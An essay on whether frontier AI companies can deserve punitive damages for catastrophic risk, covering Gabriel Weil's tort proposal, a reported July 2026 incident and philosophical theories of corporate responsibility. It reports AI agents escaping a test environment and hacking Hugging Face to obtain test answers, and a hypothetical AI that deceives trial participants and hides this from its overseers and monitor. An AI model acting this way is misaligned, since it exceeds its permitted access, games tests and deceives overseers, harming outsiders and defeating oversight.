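# Can Corporations Deserve Punishment for Risks Imposed by AI Development?

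## What would it mean to punish an AI company for a risk?

Punitive damages are money that a court awards in a civil lawsuit beyond the victim's loss, to punish the defendant or deter others. Some lawyers want courts to use them against frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, worked out the proposal in detail. Its new feature is that a developer whose system did modest damage in an incident that could easily have caused mass death would pay for the deaths that did not happen.

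One objection from the philosophy of punishment is that a company cannot be guilty because it has no mind, and that any fine is paid by shareholders, employees and customers who did not make the decisions being punished. The dispute became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and state attorneys general, regulators and campaign groups began looking for ways to hold OpenAI to account.

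### Damages that compensate and damages that punish

Both kinds of damages belong to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products. A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, money the defendant must pay to make up for the victim's loss. In theory the sum is large enough that the victim would be indifferent between suffering the injury with the money and never suffering it. A defendant can owe compensatory damages without having done anything very bad. Under strict liability, which courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a defendant must pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

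US courts can add punitive damages to compensatory damages only if the defendant acted with malice, which roughly means wanting to do harm, or with recklessness, which means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Ordinary negligence is not enough. For example, a driver who misjudges a bend is negligent, but one who sees children leaving school and speeds past them to save a minute is reckless. The judge decides whether punitive damages are available, and the jury sets the amount. Judges also review the size of the award, because constitutional due process limits how large punitive damages can be relative to compensatory ones.

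Existing law makes punitive damages depend on the defendant's state of mind and loosely ties their size to harm that someone suffered, and Weil wants to weaken both connections.

### Weil's proposal

Weil explained his reasoning to Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. When OpenAI sells a product to a customer, the price reflects what the two of them gain and lose, but not the risk to everybody else. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the textbook remedy is cost internalization, which means making whoever creates a risk bear its expected cost. For ordinary harms, compensatory damages already do this fairly well. A driver who expects to pay for any pedestrian she hits has a reason to drive carefully, or to stay at home if the trip isn't worth the risk.

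In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for relying mainly on liability rather than taxes or safety rules. A tax works for carbon dioxide, he argues, because economists can estimate the damage from one more ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. He expects the reverse with AI, where nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but investigators can often trace a harm to one system and its developer. He also thinks no one yet knows which rules would make a very capable system safe. Liability leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work that out.

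The scheme fails for the largest harms. Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs, and a lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. Even if the courts survived, the judgment could far exceed the company's assets, bankrupting it and leaving most victims uncompensated. A risk is uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil told Filan that current insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover about a thousand deaths. His own paper set the cut-off much higher, at a trillion dollars, and he regards the right figure as an open question. He would have courts assume a low limit and let companies prove otherwise. A developer that could buy a $100 billion policy would face ordinary compensatory damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward punitive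 damages.

Beyond that line, the threat of a lawsuit does not deter developers. A developer weighing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has plenty of reasons to worry, including the survival of its own staff, but it has no reason to fear an eventual court judgment.

Weil proposes that courts charge for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before it happens, since no one can collect damages afterward. They would do this in cases about near misses, incidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes. The victims of the limited harm would sue and recover their losses as usual, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe's expected cost, meaning its probability multiplied by its size.

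He gave Filan an example. Suppose that deploying a system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. Taking the world's population as eight billion and the value of a life as $10 million, the sum runs like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | $1 billion |
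| Human extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| Both | | | 8,100 | $81 billion |

Almost 99% of the total comes from extinction, the less likely outcome. A jury that thought extinction twice as probable, two chances in a million, would add $80 billion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle whether the probability was one in a million or two. The figure of $10 million per life is Filan's approximation of what US regulators use. Weil noted that tort judgments tend to be lower, largely because they leave out the value of a person's life to that person. The table also includes only people now alive, although Weil would like developers to take the loss of future generations into account too.

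Courts would divide the $81 billion price of the gamble among the lawsuits it was likely to produce. If a gamble of this kind typically produced ten winnable suits over smaller harms, each would carry $8.1 billion. But if it had only a one-in-ten chance of producing any suit, that suit would have to carry $810 billion for the developer's expected damages to match the risk, and no company could pay that. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly where small warning incidents are unlikely, because a developer that expects no such incidents doesn't expect to pay damages. He proposes compulsory liability insurance, with required coverage that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise the capital to insure itself could not deploy the system.

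Another of his examples shows how punitive damages would be divided among plaintiffs. A company has an AI system recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. Honest recruitment is slow, so the system deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant recovers $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

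The drug trial is a good example of a near miss because the system deceived the people in charge of it, and a more capable or more patient system with the same flaw could do far worse. Weil would not apply the full charge to every AI accident. He told Filan that its size should depend on how much uninsurable risk the company created, and on whether the precautions that would have prevented the actual injury would also have reduced that risk. A chatbot that misquotes an airline fare would score near zero on both counts.

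Someone still has to arrive at the 0.2% figure. Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries do when they set damages for pain. The jury would decide what the company should have thought the risk was when it made its decision, using the way the system failed as evidence. He grants that this is a formidable problem but replies that regulators face it too, before any system has failed. He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. This second reply is weaker, because errors cancel out only over many cases, and few near misses may reach a verdict. It would also be impossible to check a series of verdicts about one-in-a-million events for consistent error in one direction.

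Existing doctrine would stop most such awards. Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove malice or recklessness in a case of AI harm, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensatory damages, a ratio high enough to make courts uneasy. He would therefore allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence and even under strict liability. He argues that state courts have the power to make this change, but he would prefer legislatures to do it, because companies change their behaviour when they know the rule before they act. Weil defends these changes as deterrence. For anyone who sees punitive damages as punishment, however, dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness removes the only part of the law that made guilt a condition of the award.

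### The July 2026 incident

Weil wrote before anything had happened that resembled his examples closely. In July 2026 something did.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models running as agents, software that carries out a task with little human direction. About 700 of these agents left the test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No one at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

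Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it without knowing whose system was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It later said that five customer datasets had been accessed. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's count only if OpenAI meant its own customers. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

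The reported harms were few, and neither company described physical injury to anyone. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. If it sued and won, compensatory damages would cover costs like these and very little else.

It is harder to say whether the July incident was a near miss in Weil's sense. The agents were trying to steal test answers, which is far from a plan that ends in mass death. But hundreds of them spent days attacking an outside company, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face got in touch. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety testing firm Apollo Research, said that no human was in the loop and that more powerful agents would come soon. The bill under Weil's formula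 would depend almost entirely on how near a miss this was judged to be. The expected cost of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is $1 million if its chance is one in a million and $1 billion if its chance is one in a thousand.

The July incident was also one of many. The state of California says OpenAI admitted to its investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 of these publicly. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had attacked three organizations during tests.

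### The legal responses so far

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The FBI declined to comment that month, as Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, found that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges as of 13 October, and no report of any has appeared since. One obstacle is that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires proof of intent. Prosecutors would need a person who meant to break in, and the most likely candidates meant only to run a test. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to the operators of AI agents. A prosecution remains possible because in June, a month before the incident, the White House ordered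 the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI agents to access data unlawfully, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He was speaking as a politician, but punitive damages also depend on recklessness. By early October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

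The first lawsuit came from a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorization. LASST seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST relies in part on a recent California statute, AB 316, which prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. A plaintiff would still need to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages.

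On 12 November a coalition of nonprofits that included Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups allege that the companies knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, and want the court to block further development. Of all the suits, this one comes closest to Weil's subject because it is about the risk itself, but Weil would let development continue at a price.

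California sued four days later. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how it tests its models, and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks the remedies in its title, as well as restitution and any profits that OpenAI made from the violations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). The civil penalties, which are fines payable to the state, run to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000.

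Fines could be larger in Europe, where the EU's AI Act allows up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and is preparing formal investigations of both, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests, so lawyers doubt that it applies.

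Neither LASST nor California is asking for punitive damages. Hugging Face is the company best placed to ask for them, but it is not a plaintiff in any of these cases. Weil's proposal therefore has a plausible test case that no one is currently bringing.

### Desert and the three questions

Desert, in the philosophical sense, is what someone merits because of their own wrongdoing, whatever the later effects of the penalty. Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified because, and only as far as, the wrongdoer deserves it. Retributivists therefore have a reason to punish even when punishment will deter nobody, but they also limit punishment to what is deserved, and that limit matters more here. On this view, a judge does wrong by jailing an innocent woman to frighten the guilty, or by giving a shoplifter twenty years as an example to other shoplifters, even if the punishment deters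 crime.

Retributivists do not object to compensatory damages. If OpenAI paid for Hugging Face's forensic specialists and rebuilt servers, the payment would shift the loss to the company that caused it, and nobody would need to show that OpenAI deserved to suffer. Punitive damages exceed the loss and are meant, at least in part, to punish. Weil's version also removes the ceiling on the amount, which instead depends on the expected cost of the catastrophe. Of two companies equally at fault, one could therefore owe a thousand times more than the other because it had been working with a more dangerous system.

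The retributive objection to such awards combines three questions, and anyone who defends the awards as deserved must answer yes to all of them.

Philosophers were arguing about whether organizations can do wrong long before AI. Individualism about responsibility is the view that only human beings can be morally responsible. On that view, "OpenAI was reckless" is shorthand for a claim about particular people, such as Sam Altman (the chief executive), an engineer, or the members of a safety team. If the claim is false of each of them, then nobody was reckless. Those who disagree hold that some organizations are group agents, which form their own judgments and aims and act on them, and so can do wrong as organizations.

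If a company can do wrong, it may be reckless even when little harm follows, because recklessness depends on what the defendant knew and disregarded. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous when it tested them. But an organization's knowledge is scattered across staff, memos and dashboards, and it is not obvious whose awareness counts as the company's. People have also long disagreed about whether luck should affect punishment. Some think a drunk driver who gets home safely deserves the same punishment as one who kills a child, and others find that absurd. Under Weil's approach to damages, a company would pay for harm it risked but did not cause.

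Punishing a company also raises the question of whether the penalty reaches the wrongdoer. A company cannot go to prison. It can pay, but the loss then falls on investors whose shares lose value, employees who lose jobs or bonuses, and customers who face higher prices. Spillover is the part of a penalty's burden that falls on people who did no wrong. In OpenAI's case, it could affect people with little connection to the test that went wrong. One of the two defendants in California's suit, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit, and it cannot give the money it pays in penalties to the causes it supports.

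## Can a company be at fault in its own right?

People who blame OpenAI for the July incident seldom have a particular employee in mind. Collectivists about responsibility think these people may be speaking literally. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* gives the example of the oil company BP. Collectivists blame BP itself for the Deepwater Horizon spill and leave open whether any particular person there is also to blame.

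Procedural collectivists, who have produced most of the arguments below, think a group can be at fault in its own right only if it has an accepted way of reaching decisions, as states, universities and companies do. An AI company has such a procedure, but the millions of people who use its chatbot do not. Procedural collectivists have to show that the procedure produces judgments and decisions that belong to the company, and that someone can fairly blame the company for them. They don't need to believe that a company has feelings or a mind like a person's.

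### French's internal decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French made the best-known early case that a company can be at fault in its own right. He began with the premise that anyone accountable for an event must have caused it by doing something intentionally. A landslide can kill people, but nobody holds it accountable, because it does not act intentionally. French therefore had to show that a company can act intentionally, and that its intention is more than the intention of some identifiable person who works there.

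Peter French argued that a company can act for its own reasons because it has a corporate internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority, which settles who may decide what, and a set of rules for telling which decisions count as the company's, including the basic policies those decisions are supposed to serve. When employees act through the chart and in line with the policies, French argued, the company acts too. Rules also turn individual actions into group actions elsewhere. When more members of the House of Commons walk through the "no" lobby than the "aye" lobby, the House has literally rejected the bill.

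Suppose an AI company requires a safety committee to approve any test of a model's hacking abilities, and the committee approves one knowing that the model might reach the internet. The safety lead signs because she is tired of arguing, a manager because his bonus depends on the release date, and a third member because he trusts the other two. The company's own reason, which its policy recognizes and the approval form records, is to find out what the model can do before customers get it. On French's account, the company has intentionally run a risky test. If an engineer had started the same test without asking anyone, the act would have been hers alone, although the company might still be at fault for making it so easy.

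In the July incident, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was not something OpenAI did intentionally in French's sense. Running the test was intentional, assuming that it went through the usual channels, so any fault must lie in the decision to test those models in that way.

Critics have long complained that organization charts don't show how companies actually make decisions. If staff settle a launch in a chat thread and fill in the form afterwards, the form is poor evidence of anyone's intentions. Schäckermann (2006), in *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency*, defends French against several of his critics and considers informal decisions under the structure as well as formal ones. That approach seems right, but the further a decision strays from the written rules, the harder it is to show that the company made it and not just the manager.

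Individualists have a more basic objection. They accept that companies have organization charts and policies, but say that only the choices of the people who designed the structure and the people who go along with it matter morally. French has a partial reply, since a structure can outlast everyone who designed it, and the people now working within it may never have chosen it. This shows that a company's conduct can have a source other than the plans of its present staff. It doesn't yet show that this source can be guilty, since an old city's traffic system can also outlast its designers and kill people without being guilty of anything.

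French later added a principle he called responsive adjustment, which he developed in a 1984 article about the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. If a company causes harm and then fails to change its ways, others may reasonably treat the earlier conduct as intentional and impose sanctions for it. One escape could be bad luck, but by California's count OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times. If the early escapes led to no change in how OpenAI ran its tests, French's principle would let us treat those escapes as the company's own conduct. California's lawsuit may help to establish how much OpenAI tightened its testing between escapes.

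It would be odd if what a company does in September could change what it intended in July. The principle is more plausible as a rule of evidence. Inaction after a warning is good evidence that the company never much minded the risk, and it makes the company more blameworthy for the next escape than for the last one.

Under a theory by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, a company's guilt also depends on what it does after the crime. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, describe the theory as an answer to the problem that companies merge, split and sell themselves, so the company on trial may not be the one that committed the crime. Diamantis says it is the same company if and only if it still has the organizational shortcoming that led to the crime. An AI company could not then escape blame by moving its research into a new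 subsidiary. But a developer that truly repaired its testing procedures before the verdict would no longer be the culprit, and many people who want it punished would find that hard to accept.

### Pettit's conditions and a dangerous test

A fox can intend to kill chickens without being guilty of anything, so guilt requires more than intentions. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit sets out three further conditions, none of which mentions human beings. The agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, so that it can do right or wrong. It must be able to judge its options by what is at stake, with access to the relevant evidence. And it must have enough control to act on its judgment. Pettit and Christian List kept essentially the same conditions in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent that meets them is fit to be held responsible,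 which means only that it makes sense to ask whether it is guilty.

An AI company might have to decide whether to have several hundred agents work on realistic hacking problems in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Something of value is at stake in that decision, because if the agents get out, strangers will bear the damage.

The company can also judge the options. Its staff can put the statement "this test would expose outsiders to serious risk" to a committee, which can accept or reject it just as it would a statement about costs. The committee can draw on the results of earlier evaluations and reports of earlier escapes. Pettit doesn't require the committee to have discussed the danger. A person who never thinks about other people can still be responsible for hurting them, so long as he was able to consider them.

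Control is the hard condition for a company to meet. Whatever a company does, some human being does it, and if the engineer who starts a test controls what she does, there seems to be nothing left for the company to control. Pettit answers with the analogy of water boiling in a sealed flask until the flask cracks. A particular molecule caused the crack by striking the glass at its weak point, but the boiling also caused it, by making it nearly certain that some molecule would strike hard enough. Similarly, the engineer controls whether she starts the test, while the company controls whether the test happens, because it has set a date, hired a team and made approval the normal outcome. If she refuses, her manager will ask a colleague. Since both the engineer and the company have control, both can be responsible.

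The analogy fits a large developer with a standing schedule of tests much better than a company whose founder can cancel any test with one message. If everyone at the second company knows the founder can do this, the company's control may just be the founder's.

This condition concerns OpenAI's choice to run the test, so the company does not fail it because it lost control of its agents. Similarly, someone who opens a tiger's cage has full control over that choice, even though they cannot control the tiger.

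An agent that wholly lacks the ability to judge or to control is exempt from blame, as a small child is. An agent that has the ability but would have found it hard to use has an excuse, which reduces the blame. An AI company might offer such an excuse if its safety team had worked with a faulty monitoring tool. Pettit also believes that blaming only individuals can leave a shortfall in responsibility, but his conditions for blame do not depend on that claim.

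### Three directors and a vote

An individualist can accept all this and still say that "the company's judgment" just means what most of its decision-makers think. List and Pettit reply with a puzzle about voting.

Suppose the three directors of an AI company must decide whether to halt a test. The company's rule is to halt it if the model is dangerous and its containment may fail, and otherwise to go ahead. Director A believes both conditions hold. Director B thinks the model is dangerous but trusts the containment. Director C thinks the containment may fail but the model is harmless.

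| Director | Is the model dangerous? (p) | May containment fail? (q) | Halt the test? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority decisions are inconsistent even though each director's votes are consistent. The board finds by two votes to one that the model is dangerous, and in a separate vote finds by the same margin that containment may fail. It then votes two to one to let the test go ahead.

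Now suppose the model escapes. The minutes show that the company recognized that the model might escape and that it could do harm if it did, but proceeded anyway. We would call a person who did that reckless. Yet a lawyer reading the minutes would not find a reckless director. A voted to stop. B and C voted to proceed, but B honestly believed that the model could not get out, and C honestly believed that it would do no harm if it did. Neither believed what the company's own record implies, that a dangerous model might escape.

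This is a striking case of fault with no faulty individual, but there is a difficulty in it. List and Pettit think that an agent must keep its judgments reasonably consistent, because otherwise nobody could make sense of what it does. A company that habitually left contradictions like this one in its minutes would have a weaker claim to be an agent at all. So a group agent must have some way to resolve them, and List and Pettit proved in 2002 that every way has a price. They considered four things one might want from a voting rule:

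- It works whatever combination of consistent views the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.
- It counts every member's views equally.
- It settles each question by the votes on that question alone, and in the same way for every question.

No rule has all four properties when the questions are logically connected, as they are here.

The company could require a larger majority. With three connected questions, any majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, and on a board of three that means unanimity. But our directors don't all agree on any of the questions, so the company would have no view about the model, the containment or the test. It could instead let the chair decide, but that would ignore what the other two know. Simple majority voting would be consistent if the directors' opinions lined up from cautious to bold, because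 the majority would then always agree with the director in the middle. The opinions in the table don't line up this way, whatever order the directors are put in.

List and Pettit prefer to give up the idea that a group should settle each question by the votes on that question alone. In a premise-based procedure, the board might vote only on whether the model is dangerous and whether containment may fail, and let the decision follow from the answers. The company then halts the test, although two of its three directors want to go ahead. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own in a modest sense, because you cannot predict what it will do by counting what its members want.

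In this version, though, the company has done the right thing, and nobody needs to blame it. Reversing the rule gives a company that is both consistent and at fault. Suppose the test may run only if the model has passed its safety evaluations, the containment is sound and the monitoring would catch an escape, and suppose the directors vote on each condition separately. A doubts the evaluations, B doubts the containment and C doubts the monitoring, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the test runs. Yet each director believes that a necessary safeguard is missing and would have voted against the test if asked about it directly. The company's judgment that the test was safe is consistent with everything else it has recorded, but no director shares it.

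Item-by-item approval is a natural way to run a safety review, so the example is less artificial than it looks. It also suggests that the fault lies in the company's procedure, which produces an approval from the views of three people who each see a serious problem.

### Moen's reply: directors can count

The political philosopher Lars Moen thinks all this overlooks what the directors themselves would do. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), he argues that group members, by voting strategically, control which attitudes the group forms and are therefore responsible for what it does.

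On the first board, for example, honest votes under the premise-based procedure would halt the test, which B doesn't want. B believes that the model is dangerous, but cares more about running the test than about having the minutes record this belief. So B votes that the model is not dangerous. Only A now votes that it is, so the statement fails by two votes to one and the test goes ahead. C alone could have got the same result by voting that containment was sound.

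In an earlier paper, Moen also argued that when members misreport their beliefs on the questions they care less about, the group can end up with false beliefs, and it no longer helps to treat the group as an agent whose behaviour follows from what it believes. In our example, the minutes now imply that the company thought the model harmless, although two of the three directors thought the opposite. We have to look at B to understand why the test ran, and B is also the natural person to blame.

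The same argument applies to the board with the checklist. Any one of its directors could have stopped the test by voting against one more item. If A, who doubts the evaluations, had also voted against the containment, that item would have failed. It would have been even easier to say that the test looked unsafe, and three directors who all think so and say nothing deserve considerable blame.

Moen's argument is strong in the case of a small boardroom. Defenders of group agents reason that the group's judgment differs from its members' judgments, so the members cannot be fully responsible for it. That doesn't follow if the members could foresee the result and change it with one vote.

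The appeal to strategic voting works less well elsewhere, because B has to know the rule and have a good idea of how A and C will vote. In a large AI company, the people who contribute to a decision may never meet. One team rates how dangerous the model is, another certifies the containment, and a third starts the test once both steps are complete. No one on these teams could steer the outcome as B does, because each of them sees only part of the process.

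It also requires the right motive. Mansell and colleagues describe an argument by Amy MacArthur that members of a group can deliberate from the group's standpoint rather than their own. A director who asks "what should the company conclude, given what the three of us know?" has no reason to misreport anything. Pettit similarly hopes that a board which notices a contradiction will talk it through and vote again. Moen expects such talks to be another form of bargaining. No sensible voting rule can guarantee that honesty is always in a director's interest, so honest voting depends on the directors' character, and many boards will have some directors like B.

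Moen's argument has less support in the original case, where the directors simply voted on all three questions. B and C got what they wanted there without misreporting anything. They are responsible for the test, as Moen could say, but that does not put them at fault, because each had an honest reason. They are blameworthy only if they saw the other votes and did not ask why two of the three directors feared an escape. If someone collected the votes separately and filed them, B and C could not be blamed even for failing to ask.

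Moen's argument removes one reason for thinking that a company is sometimes responsible, but it does not show that a company never is. A collectivist can agree that B is guilty and hold that the company is guilty too. French's decision structure and Pettit's conditions do not depend on the voting paradox.

Still, Moen's reply should worry collectivists. Their argument is safest in large organizations, where nobody has the whole picture, but there it is also least clear that the company made a judgment at all. If the danger rating sits in one database and the containment report in another, and no procedure brings them together, one could equally say that the company knew both facts and ignored them or that it never formed a view. A company with good procedures for combining what its staff know is therefore easier to convict than one with none.

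### Companies built to ignore a reason

This is a special case of a problem with Pettit's whole approach. Mansell and colleagues report Garrath Williams's point that if blame depends on capability, a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated industry is less to blame for its misdeeds, because its managers could not see that they had better options. It would be strange if hiring badly made a company less blameworthy.

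Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, makes this point with companies whose rules prevent them from considering certain reasons. His example is ACME, whose decision procedure does not allow it to give up profit for the sake of the environment. ACME destroys rainforest and poisons villagers' water. Because it could not have decided otherwise, it lacks the control that List and Pettit require, so they would have to excuse it. List and Pettit noticed that such groups were possible but thought them unlikely in practice.

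An AI company could come fairly close to failing Pettit's conditions for responsibility if its charter told the committee that approves tests to consider only cost, schedule and legal exposure. An employee who raised the danger to strangers would be out of order, and the committee could not reach the judgment that a test was too dangerous for outsiders. Under Pettit's conditions this inability counts in the company's favour, but most people would hold it against the company.

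Piovarchy explains the reaction with attributionism, the view that we blame agents for the judgments about other people that their actions express. Being unable to do better usually excuses someone because the action then expresses no such judgment. A man who can't swim and fails to save a drowning child has shown nothing about what he thinks of the child. But ACME understood that the poison would harm the villagers and dumped it anyway, so its conduct expresses the judgment that harm to the villagers is no reason to stop. Piovarchy contrasts ACME with Wonka, a company that poisons a river but is not blameworthy, because it has no idea what its waste does and no reason to check.

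One might instead blame ACME for adopting such rules. Piovarchy thinks this blames ACME for the wrong thing, since the villagers are angry about their water, not about a past failure of corporate design. He also thinks it assigns the wrong amount of blame. By the same reasoning, someone who tries heroin once, knowing the risk of addiction, would be fully to blame for everything the addiction later led to.

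On this view, an AI company can be blamed if it knew the relevant facts and went ahead, and if doing so expressed an objectionable judgment about other people's safety, even if no one can show that it could have cared. This is why California's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" matters. If OpenAI had good evidence that its agents would try to escape, and ran the test without monitoring that could catch them, it resembles ACME. If it had no idea, and no reason to check, it resembles Wonka, though it is hard to see how a company testing a model's ability to break into computers could have no reason to check whether the model can escape.

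Piovarchy says of Volkswagen's emissions cheating that the company knew, or should have known, what damage it would do. But "should have known" describes negligence, and a careless company does not obviously express contempt for anybody. Someone who wants to reserve punitive damages for recklessness should therefore insist on evidence of what the company actually knew. Weil, by contrast, would allow punitive damages even under strict liability, where Wonka would be liable, and Piovarchy's theory gives no grounds for thinking that Wonka deserves punishment.

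Piovarchy thinks that, other things being equal, a government's wrong decision is more blameworthy if every voter backed it than if 51 per cent did. The same should apply to a board. But if a group regularly does wrong against its members' wishes, the blame can increase, because the procedure itself then works like a bias. An example would be an AI company that always runs its tests on schedule even though its safety staff object each time. Piovarchy compares a company whose decisions follow no pattern to a young child, which is less of an agent and so less open to blame. Williams's problem therefore partly returns, because a developer in total chaos might still be excused by its disorder, even though a merely callous one cannot plead that it was unable to care.

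Piovarchy admits that many philosophers who think blame requires control will not share his intuition about ACME. They require control because blame hurts, and they think nobody deserves to be hurt for what they could not avoid. He replies that a company feels no pain, so desert is a much less pressing concern, and blame can simply be a protest against how the company treated people. His argument makes it easier to blame a company partly by treating blame as something less than punishment. That is a reasonable defence of an angry newspaper column or a formal finding of wrongdoing. It is a much weaker defence of a billion-dollar award of punitive damages, which takes money that real people would otherwise have had.

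### Companies that answer to other people

The arguments so far concern what goes on inside a company, but *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, by Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, begins with a company's dealings with outsiders. Its opening example is United Airlines, which had a passenger, David Dao, dragged off a flight in 2017 and at first tried to blame him. The attempt to deny responsibility caused further outrage, much as it would have if a person had made it.

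They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that a moral agent is someone who can recognize other people's authority to make demands on them. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. John might stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general, or because Jane is entitled to demand that he stop. He recognizes her authority only in the second case.

For a company to be a moral agent in this sense, outsiders must be able to resent the company itself, which is easier when it is large, well known and likely to behave the same way after its staff change. They must also be able to start a dialogue with it. The company must be able to treat their complaints as reasons in their own right, consider its conduct from their point of view, and then either justify itself or admit fault, make amends and change. It need not feel anything, although some critics think blame is pointless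 when its target cannot feel guilt. Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any actual company meets these conditions.

A company cannot overhear a complaint, so to meet the requirement of dialogue it needs channels that everyone can use, directly or through a representative, and a procedure that carries complaints to the people who make decisions. Employing someone to read angry posts is not enough if that person has no duty to pass them on. An AI company would fail the requirement if it had a well-staffed press office but no way for outside complaints to reach the committee that approves tests.

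Hugging Face did get through to OpenAI in July, and OpenAI has since warned other organizations about its agents. That is the kind of response Morrison and colleagues have in mind, if OpenAI gave the warnings because those organizations were entitled to them. If it gave them only to limit its legal exposure, it was not recognizing anyone's authority. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference from one act, and Morrison and colleagues suggest looking at the reasons a company gives over time and at how it operates day to day. They add that a company whose policies require it always to deny liability cannot be a moral agent in their sense. This is awkward for a plaintiff, because the threat of an enormous award gives a company's lawyers good reason to recommend such a policy.

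Morrison and colleagues' account is more demanding than Pettit's. They illustrate this with ImpactCo, an imaginary charity that runs excellent schools in poor countries. ImpactCo learns that a member of staff has sexually abused pupils. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, concludes that the truth is unlikely to come out, and hides the abuse. ImpactCo can reason, choose and stick to its choices, so it passes the tests of French and Pettit. But its culture lets the children matter only insofar as they affect its mission. Because it cannot recognize the children's authority, Morrison and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent.

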